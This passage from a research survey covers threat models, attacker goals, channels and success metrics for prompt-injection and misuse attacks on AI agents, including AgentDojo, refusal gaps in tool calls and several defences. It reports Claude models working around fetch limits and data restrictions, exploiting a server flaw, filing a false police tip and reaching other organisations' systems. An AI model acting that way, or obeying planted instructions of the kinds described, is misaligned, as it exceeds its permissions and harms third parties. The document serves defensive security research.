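A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one. A signal unrelated to unsafe calls would have an AUC of 0.5.

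To test whether the weak signal was causing the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it in each tool run to its value for the matching chat prompt. If it were the whole cause, the reset should have eliminated nearly all the unsafe calls. It eliminated only 13–34% of them in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Where the reset worked, it was mostly because the model stopped calling tools. When models still made a call, it was unsafe 80–96% of the time. So the signal seems to influence whether a model acts more than which action it takes.

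The direction $\hat{r}$ may also be a poor measure of refusal. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more, when it should have made them refuse less. Llama's results are particularly uncertain, because its rate of unsafe calls was 29% in the main experiment but 45–61% before any intervention in the tests of its internal signal.

Rodríguez and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion using different models. When tools were present, they could still distinguish harmful from benign requests in the models' activations. But at similar levels of apparent harm, the models were less likely to refuse than they were without tools. This suggests that the models still detected the harm but required a higher level of it before refusing.

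*Mind the GAP* proposes that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mostly affects the text. Nawal and colleagues found some evidence against a complete separation. They trained their seven models on written refusals to 80 harmful requests and ordinary answers to 80 benign ones, with no tool calls in the training data. Three of the models then called the tool less often on harmful requests, by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and still called it on at least 94.9% of benign requests.

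The same training damaged tool use in the other four. Two of them stopped making tool calls on benign requests, much like some of the defended agents that Li and Zhao tested. The researchers trained each model only once, so this is a pilot result, but it shows that training on text can sometimes change what a model does with tools.

### A safe reply after unsafe steps

Mia and colleagues compared an agent's final replies with the steps that led to them. They ran the agent on AgentHarm requests under three published attacks and used a language model to judge each part of the run separately. They then added a self-evaluation defence.

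| Attack | Unsafe part measured | Unsafe, no defence | Harmful final replies, no defence | Unsafe, with self-evaluation | Harmful final replies, with self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Plans | 91.49% | 11.54% | 93.62% | 0% |
| MINJA | Memory | 93.18% | 17.31% | 95.65% | 0% |
| AgenticRed | Plans | 35.14% | 25.00% | 26.09% | 0% |

Without any attack, 26.00% of plans were unsafe and 13.46% of final replies were harmful. TRACE therefore made the plans much less safe, while the replies appeared slightly less harmful. With self-evaluation, the agent would have scored perfectly on a test of its final replies under every attack. But under AgenticRed with self-evaluation, the judge still rated 60% of the task-related tool interactions as unsafe.

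The experiment was small. The percentages for final replies are consistent with a sample of 52 prompts, so the apparent improvement under TRACE is a change from seven harmful replies to six. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, chose the tools and another, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the replies, so a mismatch between actions and words may partly reflect differences between the two models. The judge rated 75% of the task-related tool interactions as unsafe before any attack and 68.42% under TRACE, so the results show no sign that the worse plans led to worse tool use.

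### Harmful users and hostile third parties

These experiments show that refusal rates in chat are not a safe substitute for testing tool calls. A few clear cases where a model's chat refusals do not match its tool calls would be enough to support this conclusion, and there are many, across different models and scoring methods. The exact rates are much less certain, because most of the models are small and newer models have since replaced the six frontier models from February. System prompts alone could also change the results a great deal. For example, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs under one prompt and 73% under another.

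The experiments also provide little evidence about indirect prompt injection, because the unsafe request nearly always came from the user. They mainly tested whether the model would refuse that user. Gupta and colleagues note that their setup cannot produce an attack hidden in a tool's output.

Alice's assistant leaks her account number, but the summary she receives contains no refusal, so the run is not a gap case. Conditioned divergence would also leave it out, because a chatbot would have no reason to refuse Alice's request. The checks on individual tool calls might catch the leak, but only if someone had written a check for account numbers in web addresses.

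A model that reliably refuses harmful users might still follow instructions in a stranger's email. To measure that, researchers have to plant instructions in the data its tools return, as AgentDojo does.

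## Attacker goals and attacker access

Hostile third parties are only one of several sources of harm that a threat model for agents might cover.

### Users and third parties

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested coding agents, which write and run their own programs, on 36 tasks with a robot arm. The agent sees the scene through a camera, can read files, emails and web pages, and moves the arm by running code. Sun and Zhang sort the tasks by where the danger comes from:

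- An unaware user asks for something that would normally be fine. In one task, the user wants a power strip wiped, but the cloth is visibly wet. The agent should notice the danger and stop or ask.
- A malicious user wants the harm, such as a prohibited image on a canvas. The agent should refuse.
- A third party plants instructions in something the agent reads for an innocent user. One email falsely claims that a joint of the arm can turn only 40 degrees, and the agent may respond by lowering the joint's configured limit from 320 degrees.

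With an unaware user, the request alone may not reveal the danger. Let $I$ be the request, $K$ the agent's general knowledge and $O$ what it observes, and let $h = 1$ if the information given is enough to conclude that the request is unsafe. Sun and Zhang call a risk environment-grounded if

$$h(I, K) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad h(I, K, O) = 1.$$

Turning on a switch is usually harmless, but it can start a fire if the switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. A judge who reads only the request will miss this danger, even if they are an expert on soldering irons, because the request doesn't show what the switch powers or where the iron is.

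Sun and Zhang tested three recent models, including GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort. The agents caused the harm in 72–94% of tasks overall and in 82–91% of those with planted instructions. The second range is consistent with 11 tasks, which would mean the best and worst results differ by one task. No agent refused or asked for confirmation, so the runs without harm were failed attempts. Astra caused harm more often at high effort than at low effort, probably because it was better at completing the tasks.

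### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm through its own choices when nobody intends it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report from October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal use:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
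- working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and withheld many details to protect the organisations involved.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives more detail on one case. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it in October.

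Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The company is changing Claude's training and has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had covered four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. These incidents partly resemble the unaware-user case, since the testers had set a task that would have been harmless in the simulation they described.

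It is debatable whether a threat model should cover harm without an attacker. One reason to leave it out is that there is no adversary whose goal or access the threat model could limit. How often an agent makes mistakes in ordinary use is a different question from what a determined opponent could make it do. A filter for hostile emails would not have prevented the false tip in Philadelphia. Costa and colleagues note that a model's mistakes can have consequences similar to those of an attack, but the adversary in their threat model manipulates data. *Agent-Sentry* excludes ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

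However, persistence makes an agent behave somewhat like an attacker. An agent that keeps trying after a tool blocks it may find a small gap in a safeguard, as Claude did with the limits on fetching pages. An engineer who treats mistakes as random might accept such a gap, expecting the agent to hit it only rarely.

Whether a security claim covers these cases depends on what it guarantees. David and colleagues' contract theorem holds for any sequence of actions an agent proposes, so it applies whether those actions result from a stranger's influence or the agent's own persistence. A guarantee that hostile emails cannot influence an agent would be much narrower, since an agent that satisfied it could still send false tips to the police.

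### What an attacker wants

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun) lists seven goals for attacks on agents: leaking data, subverting the agent's behaviour, gaining privileges, wasting resources, committing fraud, gaining a lasting foothold and compromising the software supply chain. Some of these are usually means to others. For example, an attacker may gain privileges to steal data. The paper separates such "enablers" from outcomes.

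For a threat model, we can reduce the list to four goals:

- Disclosure means that information reaches someone who should not have it.
- Unauthorised change means that the agent alters something without permission, as when it transfers money to a fraudster.
- Loss of service or added cost means that the agent stops being useful or becomes expensive to run. Costa and colleagues give the examples of making an agent take extra turns or use costly tools unnecessarily.
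- Lasting influence means that the attacker affects later sessions.

The first three roughly match the traditional security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Lasting influence often also helps attackers reach other goals, but it needs its own category because a single-session test may miss it.

An attack can serve several goals at once. For example, an attacker who lowers a robot arm's joint limit makes an unauthorised change, reduces the arm's usefulness, and affects every later session until someone corrects the limit.

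### Goals as predicates over traces

We can define a goal precisely as a predicate over traces, a function $g$ that returns 1 if a run meets the goal and 0 otherwise. Here the trace $\tau$ also includes the environment state after each step, $d_0, d_1, \ldots, d_n$.

| Goal | When $g(\tau) = 1$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A call carries the secret somewhere the attacker can read it | A request to the stranger's website contains Alice's account number |
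| Unauthorised change | The final state $d_n$ contains the change the attacker wanted | The joint's configured limit is 40 degrees |
| Loss of service or added cost | The task is unfinished, or the run costs more than a set amount | The assistant makes 500 paid searches to summarise one email |
| Lasting influence | A later run acts on something the attacker planted | A false note in memory sends next month's order to the wrong address |

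The predicate for disclosure detects only direct leaks. If Alice's assistant fetched one of two harmless pages depending on whether her account number was odd or even, the stranger would learn something about the number even though no request contained it. To detect this, we would have to compare runs with different account numbers.

Lasting influence requires $\tau$ to cover several sessions. Sun and Zhang use a shortcut for attacks on the robot's settings. If $\theta'$ is the configuration at the end of a run and $\theta_{\text{adv}}$ is the one the attacker wanted, the attack succeeds when

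$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

They don't have to run a later session, because every later run would start with the altered settings. But if they skip it, they also count changes that someone would have noticed and reversed before the arm moved again.

Once we have a predicate, we can write the attacker's problem as an optimisation. Let $w$ be the content that the agent would have read anyway, $\delta$ the text that the attacker adds and $w \oplus \delta$ the combination. Sun and Zhang's third-party attacker solves

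$$\max_{\delta}\ \Pr\left[\,g_{\text{adv}}(\tau) = 1 \;\middle|\; I,\ d_0,\ w \oplus \delta\,\right].$$

This improves on the optimisation form of the text threat model because the attacker no longer chooses the user's request $I$, and success depends on what happens during the run instead of on a target reply.

Sun and Zhang also use a predicate that does not mention an attacker. They define a set $\mathcal{U}$ of unsafe states, such as a fire or an injury, and call a trace unsafe if $d_t \in \mathcal{U}$ at any step $t$. This predicate applies regardless of who caused the danger, so it covers unaware users and the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks. The two predicates can give different results for the same trace. If a planted email confuses the agent and it knocks over a beaker of acid, the trace is unsafe, but an attacker who only wanted to change the settings has failed.

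### A particular action or any deviation

Some threat models give the attacker one particular aim. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, study applications that combine a developer's instruction $s_t$ with data from outside. The attacker contaminates the data, turning it into $x_c$, so that the language model $f$ performs a task the attacker has chosen:

$$f(s_t \,\|\, x_c) = y_e,$$

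where $\|$ joins two strings and $y_e$ is an output that completes the attacker's task. In this example the output is text, but for an agent we could require a particular tool call $c^*$ instead.

*Agent-Sentry* sets a broader goal, which is to make the agent take any action beyond those in the user's request. The attacker may redirect the agent entirely, make it deviate partway through or add actions to the original task. If $A$ is the set of authorised calls, we can write the two kinds of goal as

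$$g_{\text{target}}(\tau) = 1 \iff c^* \text{ occurs in } \tau,$$

$$g_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = 1 \iff \text{some call in } \tau \text{ is not in } A.$$

Suppose a tester sends 100 hostile emails to Alice's assistant, each asking it to leak her account number. The assistant leaks the number in 10 runs, and in another 15 it does something else she never authorised, such as forwarding the email to her colleagues. The attack success rate is 10% for the targeted goal and 25% for any unauthorised action.

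A defence that prevents every deviation also prevents every targeted attack in which $c^*$ is unauthorised. Preventing every deviation is therefore a stronger guarantee, but it is harder to test because the tester has to know what $A$ contains. Targeted goals are easier to test because the benchmark's designers choose $c^*$ themselves, which probably helps explain why benchmarks such as AgentDojo use them.

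An attacker can also succeed without making the agent deviate from the user's task. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives the example of a research paper with a hidden instruction to review it favourably. A language model that obeys the instruction still writes the review the user asked for. *Agent-Sentry* excludes attacks that affect only the agent's text, such as a misleading summary or a reply that contains a phishing link. Liu and colleagues cover attacks on text, but their detector is less effective when the attacker's task is the same as the legitimate one.

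### Channels

An attacker needs some way to get text to the agent. The main channels differ in who can write to them:

| Channel | Who can usually write to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The user | A request for a prohibited image |
| Retrieved content | Anyone who can send an email or publish a page | The stranger's email to Alice |
| Tool result | Whoever controls the service or software behind the tool | A robot driver that returns instructions along with the arm's position |
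| Tool description | The tool's developer or distributor | A description that changes after someone has approved the tool |
| Memory | Anyone whose words the agent might save | A false note from an earlier session |
| Another agent | Whoever controls or has misled that agent | A message asking for a confidential file |

Retrieved content usually reaches the model as a tool result, but the two channels involve different attackers. A stranger who emails Alice controls the text of that email but not the mail server. Someone who controls the server could alter any message or forge one from her bank. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat these as separate adversaries, a malicious content provider and a compromised service.

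Threat models also differ in what the attacker may do within a channel. In *On Task, Off Track*, the attacker can insert text at set places but cannot edit, delete, replace or reorder what is already there. Liu and colleagues let the attacker change the data in any way. That attacker could remove a warning as well as add an instruction, so a defence that depends on the original content might fail.

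*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, objects to threat models that let the attacker modify the external environment freely. It cites a 2025 work by Liu and colleagues, probably *DataSentinel*. The paper accepts that the assumption is useful for validating defences but argues that it overstates what real attackers can do. It limits its own attacker to "realistic attack surfaces" without specifying which surfaces qualify.

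The objection holds only for some channels. The stranger wrote the email to Alice, so it is realistic to assume full control of that email, but not of her whole mailbox. A threat model should therefore specify how much control the attacker has over each channel, instead of granting or denying control of the whole environment.

### Knowledge, attempts and feedback

The terms white-box and black-box mostly describe an attacker's access to the model, such as whether they have its weights. Hofer and colleagues separate this from knowledge of the particular target, such as exactly what Alice will ask. An attacker might have either one without the other.

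*On Task, Off Track* shows how much a black-box attacker can know. The program that generates its attacks has no access to the model's weights or activations, but it receives the user's request, the relevant original content, an acceptable answer and the criteria for checking the result. The stranger who emails Alice would probably have none of this information.

Sun and Zhang's formula leaves this kind of knowledge open. If the attacker picks a new $\delta$ for every request $I$ and starting state $d_0$, the formula describes someone who knows both in advance. An attacker who doesn't know them has to choose one text that works well on average. Writing $p(\delta, I, d_0)$ for the probability of success and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over requests and starting states, we have

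$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[p(\delta, I, d_0)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ p(\delta, I, d_0)\Big].$$

The left side is the highest success rate an attacker can achieve with a single text, and the right side is the highest they can achieve by tailoring the text to each task. A benchmark that tailors its attacks to each task estimates the right side, so it may overstate the success rate of an attacker who sends the same email to a million people.

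The number of attempts matters too. In the coding-agent figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite, the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the rate after $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k,$$

which gives about 99% for a hundred attempts. The real rate rose much more slowly, probably because some cases were far harder to attack than others. We therefore can't calculate the risk from many attempts using the success rate for one.

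*AutoPI* (2026), a system for testing agents with adaptive attacks, reports success rates for different numbers of attempts. It compares attack methods using equal amounts of computation instead of equal numbers of attempts, since one method may do far more computation before each try. In practice, each failed attempt also risks exposing the attacker, since Alice might ignore one odd email but would probably notice a hundred.

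Timing can also change what an attacker can do. The stranger cannot change an email after sending it, but could change a page on a website they control after the assistant's first visit, and so adapt the attack during the run. A threat model that lets the attacker plant text only before the run begins excludes this kind of adaptation.

Finally, an attacker may get feedback. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* assumes that the attacker can refine the hostile text through trial and error with the system. In Costa and colleagues' model, the attacker cannot read the language model's inputs or outputs but can see the effects of some tool calls, such as visits to a public website. The stranger gets this kind of feedback from the website's log, where a request shows that the attack worked. If no request appears, the assistant may have refused, a monitor may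 have blocked the request, or Alice may never have asked for a summary.

A black-box attacker in the text threat model reads every response and so learns much more from each failure than the stranger does. The stranger could get better feedback by practising on another copy of the assistant, if one is publicly available with a similar configuration.

### How published assumptions compare

The threat models behind four defences make rather different assumptions:

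| Work | Trusted | What the attacker can write | What the attacker knows or sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | User messages, system messages, tool descriptions and the model | Data that tools obtain from untrusted sources | User messages, the agent's configuration and the effects of some tool calls |
| *Agent-Sentry* | The user, system prompt, surrounding program and tool code; the model only at the start | Data that tools retrieve from third parties | Not specified |
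| Liu and colleagues | The developer's instruction, the application and the detector | All of the outside data | Everything except the detector's secret key |
| Wang and colleagues | The user | External resources that a real attacker could reach | Not specified |

None of the four lets the attacker write the instruction that sets the task, so their security results do not cover a malicious user.

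Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are public as well as trusted. This assumes an attacker who knows a lot, but it also means that leaking a user message does not count as a disclosure. If Alice typed her account number into her request, the number would not be secret under a literal reading of their model. A developer who wanted to protect it would have to label user messages as confidential.

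Trusting tool descriptions is reasonable if someone has checked every tool and the tools do not change. It is riskier when a developer installs tools from strangers. In one of the attack routes in Sun and Zhang's study, the attacker distributes a robot driver as a performance improvement.

*Agent-Sentry* lists the language model as trustworthy but also assumes that an attacker may compromise it during a run. As in Costa and colleagues' threat model, no one has tampered with the language model before the run, but hostile text can steer it.

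But this assumption is a problem for *Agent-Sentry*'s defence, which checks where the arguments of each tool call came from. The agent reports these sources itself, so an attacker who influences the agent might cause it to report them falsely. *Agent-Sentry* acknowledges that the reports are not fully trustworthy on their own and combines them with other checks. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks while allowing about 95% of legitimate runs, but those rates may not hold against an attacker who also tries to falsify the reports.

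Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nearly everything except a secret key used in their defence. The defence tells a second language model to repeat the key while ignoring the data that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the data, so the detector flags the data as contaminated. They train this second model to be easy to hijack, which makes the detector more sensitive. An attacker who knew the key could avoid detection by telling the model to repeat it, but it is reasonable to assume that the attacker doesn't know the key because the defender picks it at random.

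### Worst-case and realistic attackers

A strong threat model has the advantage that its guarantees carry over to weaker attackers. Let $V(\mathcal{A})$ be the highest probability of success that any attacker in a class $\mathcal{A}$ can achieve. If every attacker in $\mathcal{A}$ also belongs to a larger class $\mathcal{A}'$, then

$$V(\mathcal{A}) \le V(\mathcal{A}').$$

A proof that limits $V(\mathcal{A}')$ therefore also limits $V(\mathcal{A})$. But an experiment only measures the success of the attacks that researchers try, and $V(\mathcal{A}')$ could be much higher than that. Researchers could assume full access to a model's weights, use that access badly and report a lower success rate than a skilled attacker would achieve without it.

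The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the quality of the attack matters as well as the attacker's access. Their training reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 7.59% to 1.26% for one model and from 16.97% to 1.05% for another. On a different benchmark, they also tried an adaptive attack that uses reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) to find text that works. They report a final attack success rate of just under 20%, compared with more than 60% for Meta SecAlign. Since the benchmarks differ, we can't tell how much of the gap between about 1% and nearly 20% comes from the stronger attack.

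Worst-case testing can also make a useful defence look worthless. A filter that recognises common hostile phrases will fail against someone who can study it and rewrite the text, but it may still stop most of the crude attacks that ordinary users face. *AutoPI* calls its threat model deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely know the target system so well. It argues that once a model resists most standard attacks, the remaining question is whether any technique can break it, and that a well-informed attacker with many attempts is best placed to find out.

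Realistic assumptions about what attackers know can become outdated faster than assumptions about where they can write. One person can extract a system prompt and publish it for everyone, but write access to Alice's private files does not spread this way. It therefore seems sensible to assume that attackers know almost everything about a system's design, but to limit the channels they can write to according to how people use the system. There may be no natural limit to set on attempts and feedback, so reporting results for several limits is more informative than picking one.

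### What practitioners' lists provide

Security teams often begin with a published list of threats instead of a formal threat model. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. One entry, shown in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, covers adversaries who use their access to an agent to invoke its tools, which may let them retrieve sensitive data, run arbitrary instructions or reach tools that users cannot access directly.

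The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes ranked lists of software risks. Wang and colleagues report that its 2026 list for agent applications ranks prompt injection first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite an OWASP entry on unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that waste computing power or run up bills.

These lists give people shared names for attacks and help them notice threats they might overlook. A developer who had considered only data theft might learn from OWASP's list that an attacker could also run up a large bill. Rankings can also help a small team decide what to work on first.

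A list of attacks does not define when a system is secure. The ATLAS entry on tool invocation, for example, does not specify what the attacker can write or know, how many attempts are allowed, which components are trusted or what counts as success. A system that defends against every attack on the list may still be vulnerable to others.

Attack categories depend on what their designers wanted to distinguish. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, found that more than twenty public datasets describe prompt injections in incompatible vocabularies. Some sort the attacks by how the text reaches the model, others by the attacker's goal or the method used to generate the text. Damianakis and Psounis propose six classes based on how the injected instruction subverts the model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 37 attack papers by whether the attacker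 uses rules of thumb or optimisation to write the hostile text. These categories are useful for checking that a test includes varied attacks, but they do not determine which attacks a defence has to withstand.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun come closer to a formal model with a graph of how attacks spread. Each node is a stage of the agent's work or a state of the system, and each arrow gives the technique and conditions needed to move from one node to the next. In Alice's case, the arrows would run from the stranger's email to the model, then to a tool call, and then to the stranger's server. A defender can use the graph to find places to interrupt an attack. But the graph has no loops, while an agent keeps returning to the model and may read its own notes months later. To represent this, the defender would need separate nodes for each step and session.

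The ATLAS entry also applies to Alice's assistant, because the stranger gets it to use a tool for fetching web pages. Two developers could report that they had tested for this threat even if one had sent a single hostile email and the other had spent a month tailoring thousands of them to Alice's requests.

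## Success conditions for attacks on agents

Two developers who send an assistant the same hostile emails can report different attack success rates if they count different things as a success. Most published tests check the agent's reply, the names of the tools it called, its trace, or the environment state.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest test applies a judge to the reply, as in the text threat model, and an attack succeeds if $J(x, y) = 1$. In one judge prompt from *On Task, Off Track*, a language model has to decide whether a response completes a given task, even incorrectly.

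A second kind of test matches the tools called. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, study attackers who add their own tools to an agent's toolkit and try to get the agent to use them. The attacker wants to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_q}\big[\mathbb{1}(\mathrm{Agent}(q, \theta_{\text{malicious}}) = a_m)\big],$$

where $q$ is a user's request drawn from a distribution $\pi_q$, $\theta_{\text{malicious}}$ stands for whatever the attacker has altered, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the agent performs the malicious action $a_m$ and 0 otherwise. The expression is therefore a probability of success. The benchmark counts $a_m$ as performed if the agent uses every attack tool. If $T^e$ is the set of attack tools and $\mathrm{tools}(\tau)$ is the set of tools used in the trace, the success condition is

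$$T^e \subseteq \mathrm{tools}(\tau).$$

Counting an attack as successful whenever the agent uses an attack tool is easy to check, but it can be misleading. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that Agent Security Bench (ASB) added the attack tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When they let the agent choose freely from all the tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Some of the attack tools also did nothing harmful, yet ASB counted any use of them as a successful attack.

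A third kind of test applies a predicate to the trace. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, an attack succeeds if

$$\Phi_{t_{\text{adv}}}(\tau) = 1,$$

where $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's task. A similar predicate, $\Phi_{t_u}$, decides whether the agent completed the user's task $t_u$. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) builds such predicates from yes-or-no checks on tool calls, their arguments and the emails the agent sent, joined by AND and OR. If a check concerns free text, a program extracts the relevant field, such as the body of an email, and asks a language model about it three times. Two yes answers are enough. The judge never sees the rest of the trace, so an attacker has less opportunity to hijack it, although the extracted field may still contain the attacker's words.

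The fourth kind compares the environment state before the run, $d_0$, with the state after it, $d_n$. An attack succeeds if $S(d_0, d_n) = 1$ for some fixed function $S$. Hofer and colleagues chose this test partly because it distinguishes real tool calls from hallucinated ones. But it misses any change that the agent reverses before the run ends, such as making a calendar public for a minute.

In Alice's case, whether the attack is detected depends on the success condition. A judge of the reply again finds nothing wrong. A match on the web-fetching tool detects the attack, but it would also flag a run in which Alice had asked the assistant to open a link. A trace predicate for disclosure detects the leak, unless the assistant encoded the number. The state comparison may miss the attack, because fetching a page can leave Alice's mailbox, accounts and files unchanged. It works only if the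 recorded state includes a log of the requests that the stranger's website received.

### AgentDojo

The best-known state comparison is in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four simulated environments. Each has a set of tools and a state made up of ordinary program objects, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, filled with invented data.

Each user task consists of a written request, a function that checks whether the agent fulfilled it, and a list of tool calls that would fulfill it. Each injection task has the same parts for an attacker's goal. Emails, files and other parts of the environments contain placeholders where the test program inserts the attacker's text. In the banking environment, for example, the user might ask the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. After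 the run, one function checks whether the agent paid the bill and another whether it paid the attacker.

Both functions are deterministic code. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an attack that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

They paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gave 629 security cases. *SecOPD* (2026) reports the numbers for a later version, 1.2.1:

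| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks, 2024 | Security cases, 2024 | Security cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All the new cases are in Workspace, whose share of the total rose from 38% to 59%. Averages over all cases are therefore not directly comparable between the two versions, even for the same model and attack.

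AgentDojo has three metrics:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task despite the attack.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Utility under attack and attack success can overlap, because an agent can pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker. The 2024 definition of utility under attack rules this out by requiring no adversarial side effects, but the checks do not fully enforce it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested GPT-4o without a defence, utility under attack was 50.01% and the attack success rate was 57.69%. These add up to 107.7%, so the agent must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 7.7% of cases.

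Some of the utility checks were also too strict. In one task, the agent must summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails. In other cases, the attacker's text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could have completed the task. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed such problems, utility under attack for an undefended GPT-4o rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.

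### Scores since 2024

The models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 completed fewer than 66% of user tasks even without an attack. The most effective version of their standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. These figures are now only of historical interest.

Several defences have since reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks to near zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a second language model to rewrite every tool result without the suspicious instructions. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell to 0%, while benign utility fell from 83.02% to 74.09%. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) kept raw tool results away from the main agent and used separate worker agents to extract the information it needed. This reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini from 30.66% to 0.78% with no loss of utility. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues,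 2026) trained a small model to check each tool call before it runs. On AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, this cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, and utility fell by 2.8 percentage points.

When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four AI companies in 2026, only Meta's used AgentDojo. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, and Google had published no results for prompt injection. A single figure for prompt injection would also hide the difference between direct and indirect attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), one version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of automated direct attacks, but indirect attacks succeeded 2.94–3.77% of the time on average, depending on the version.

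### Deviation from the clean trace

Success can also mean that an attack changed what the agent did. Wen and colleagues let $\tau$ be the trace for a request when every tool result is clean, and $\tau'$ the trace for the same request when one result contains planted instructions. An indirect prompt injection occurs when

$$\Delta(\tau, \tau') > 0,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the actions or the observations diverge. This definition has the advantage that nobody needs to know the attacker's goal or list the forbidden actions in advance.

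Taken literally, however, the condition can hold as soon as the agent reads the attacker's text, because an email with an added instruction is a different observation. Comparing only the actions would avoid this. But two clean runs may also differ by chance, so a tester would have to compare many clean runs with many attacked runs.

A more serious difficulty with trace deviation is that new content should often change what an agent does. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to add a meeting to her calendar at the time given in an email. If the sender changes the time from two o'clock to three, the assistant should create a different entry. If a shop's checkout page asks customers to log in first, a shopping agent should take an extra step. Trace deviation counts both changes as attacks. To exclude them, a tester has to decide which content the agent was supposed to act on, so the definition still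 depends on a judgment about authority that it seemed not to need.

The definition can also miss attacks. In Wen and colleagues' formal model, the trace ends before the agent writes its final reply. If a hostile email made the assistant give Alice a false summary but changed none of its tool calls, comparing the actions would not detect the attack. Wen and colleagues' experiments use the benchmarks' ordinary checks, so the reported rates do not depend on $\Delta$.

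AgentDojo seldom tests whether an agent can respond properly to new content. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way. The paper introduces a benchmark with 60 user tasks and 560 security cases. Every user task requires the agent to revise its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

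Some defences that had looked excellent became useless on these tasks. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, had an attack success rate of 0% but also completed 0% of the user tasks, the same scores as an agent that takes no actions. Meta SecAlign kept most of its usefulness, completing 53.35% of tasks under attack, but its attack success rate was 8.98%, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo.

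### Hard cases

The table below applies the four tests to variations on Alice's case. The trace predicate requires a completed request containing her account number to the stranger's website, and the state comparison includes the website's log.

| What happens | Reply | Tools called | Trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the number and summarises the email | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
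| It fetches the stranger's page but forgets to include the number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A monitor blocks the request | 0 | 1 if attempts count | 0 | 0 |
| Alice asked it to send the number there, and it confirms that it did | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

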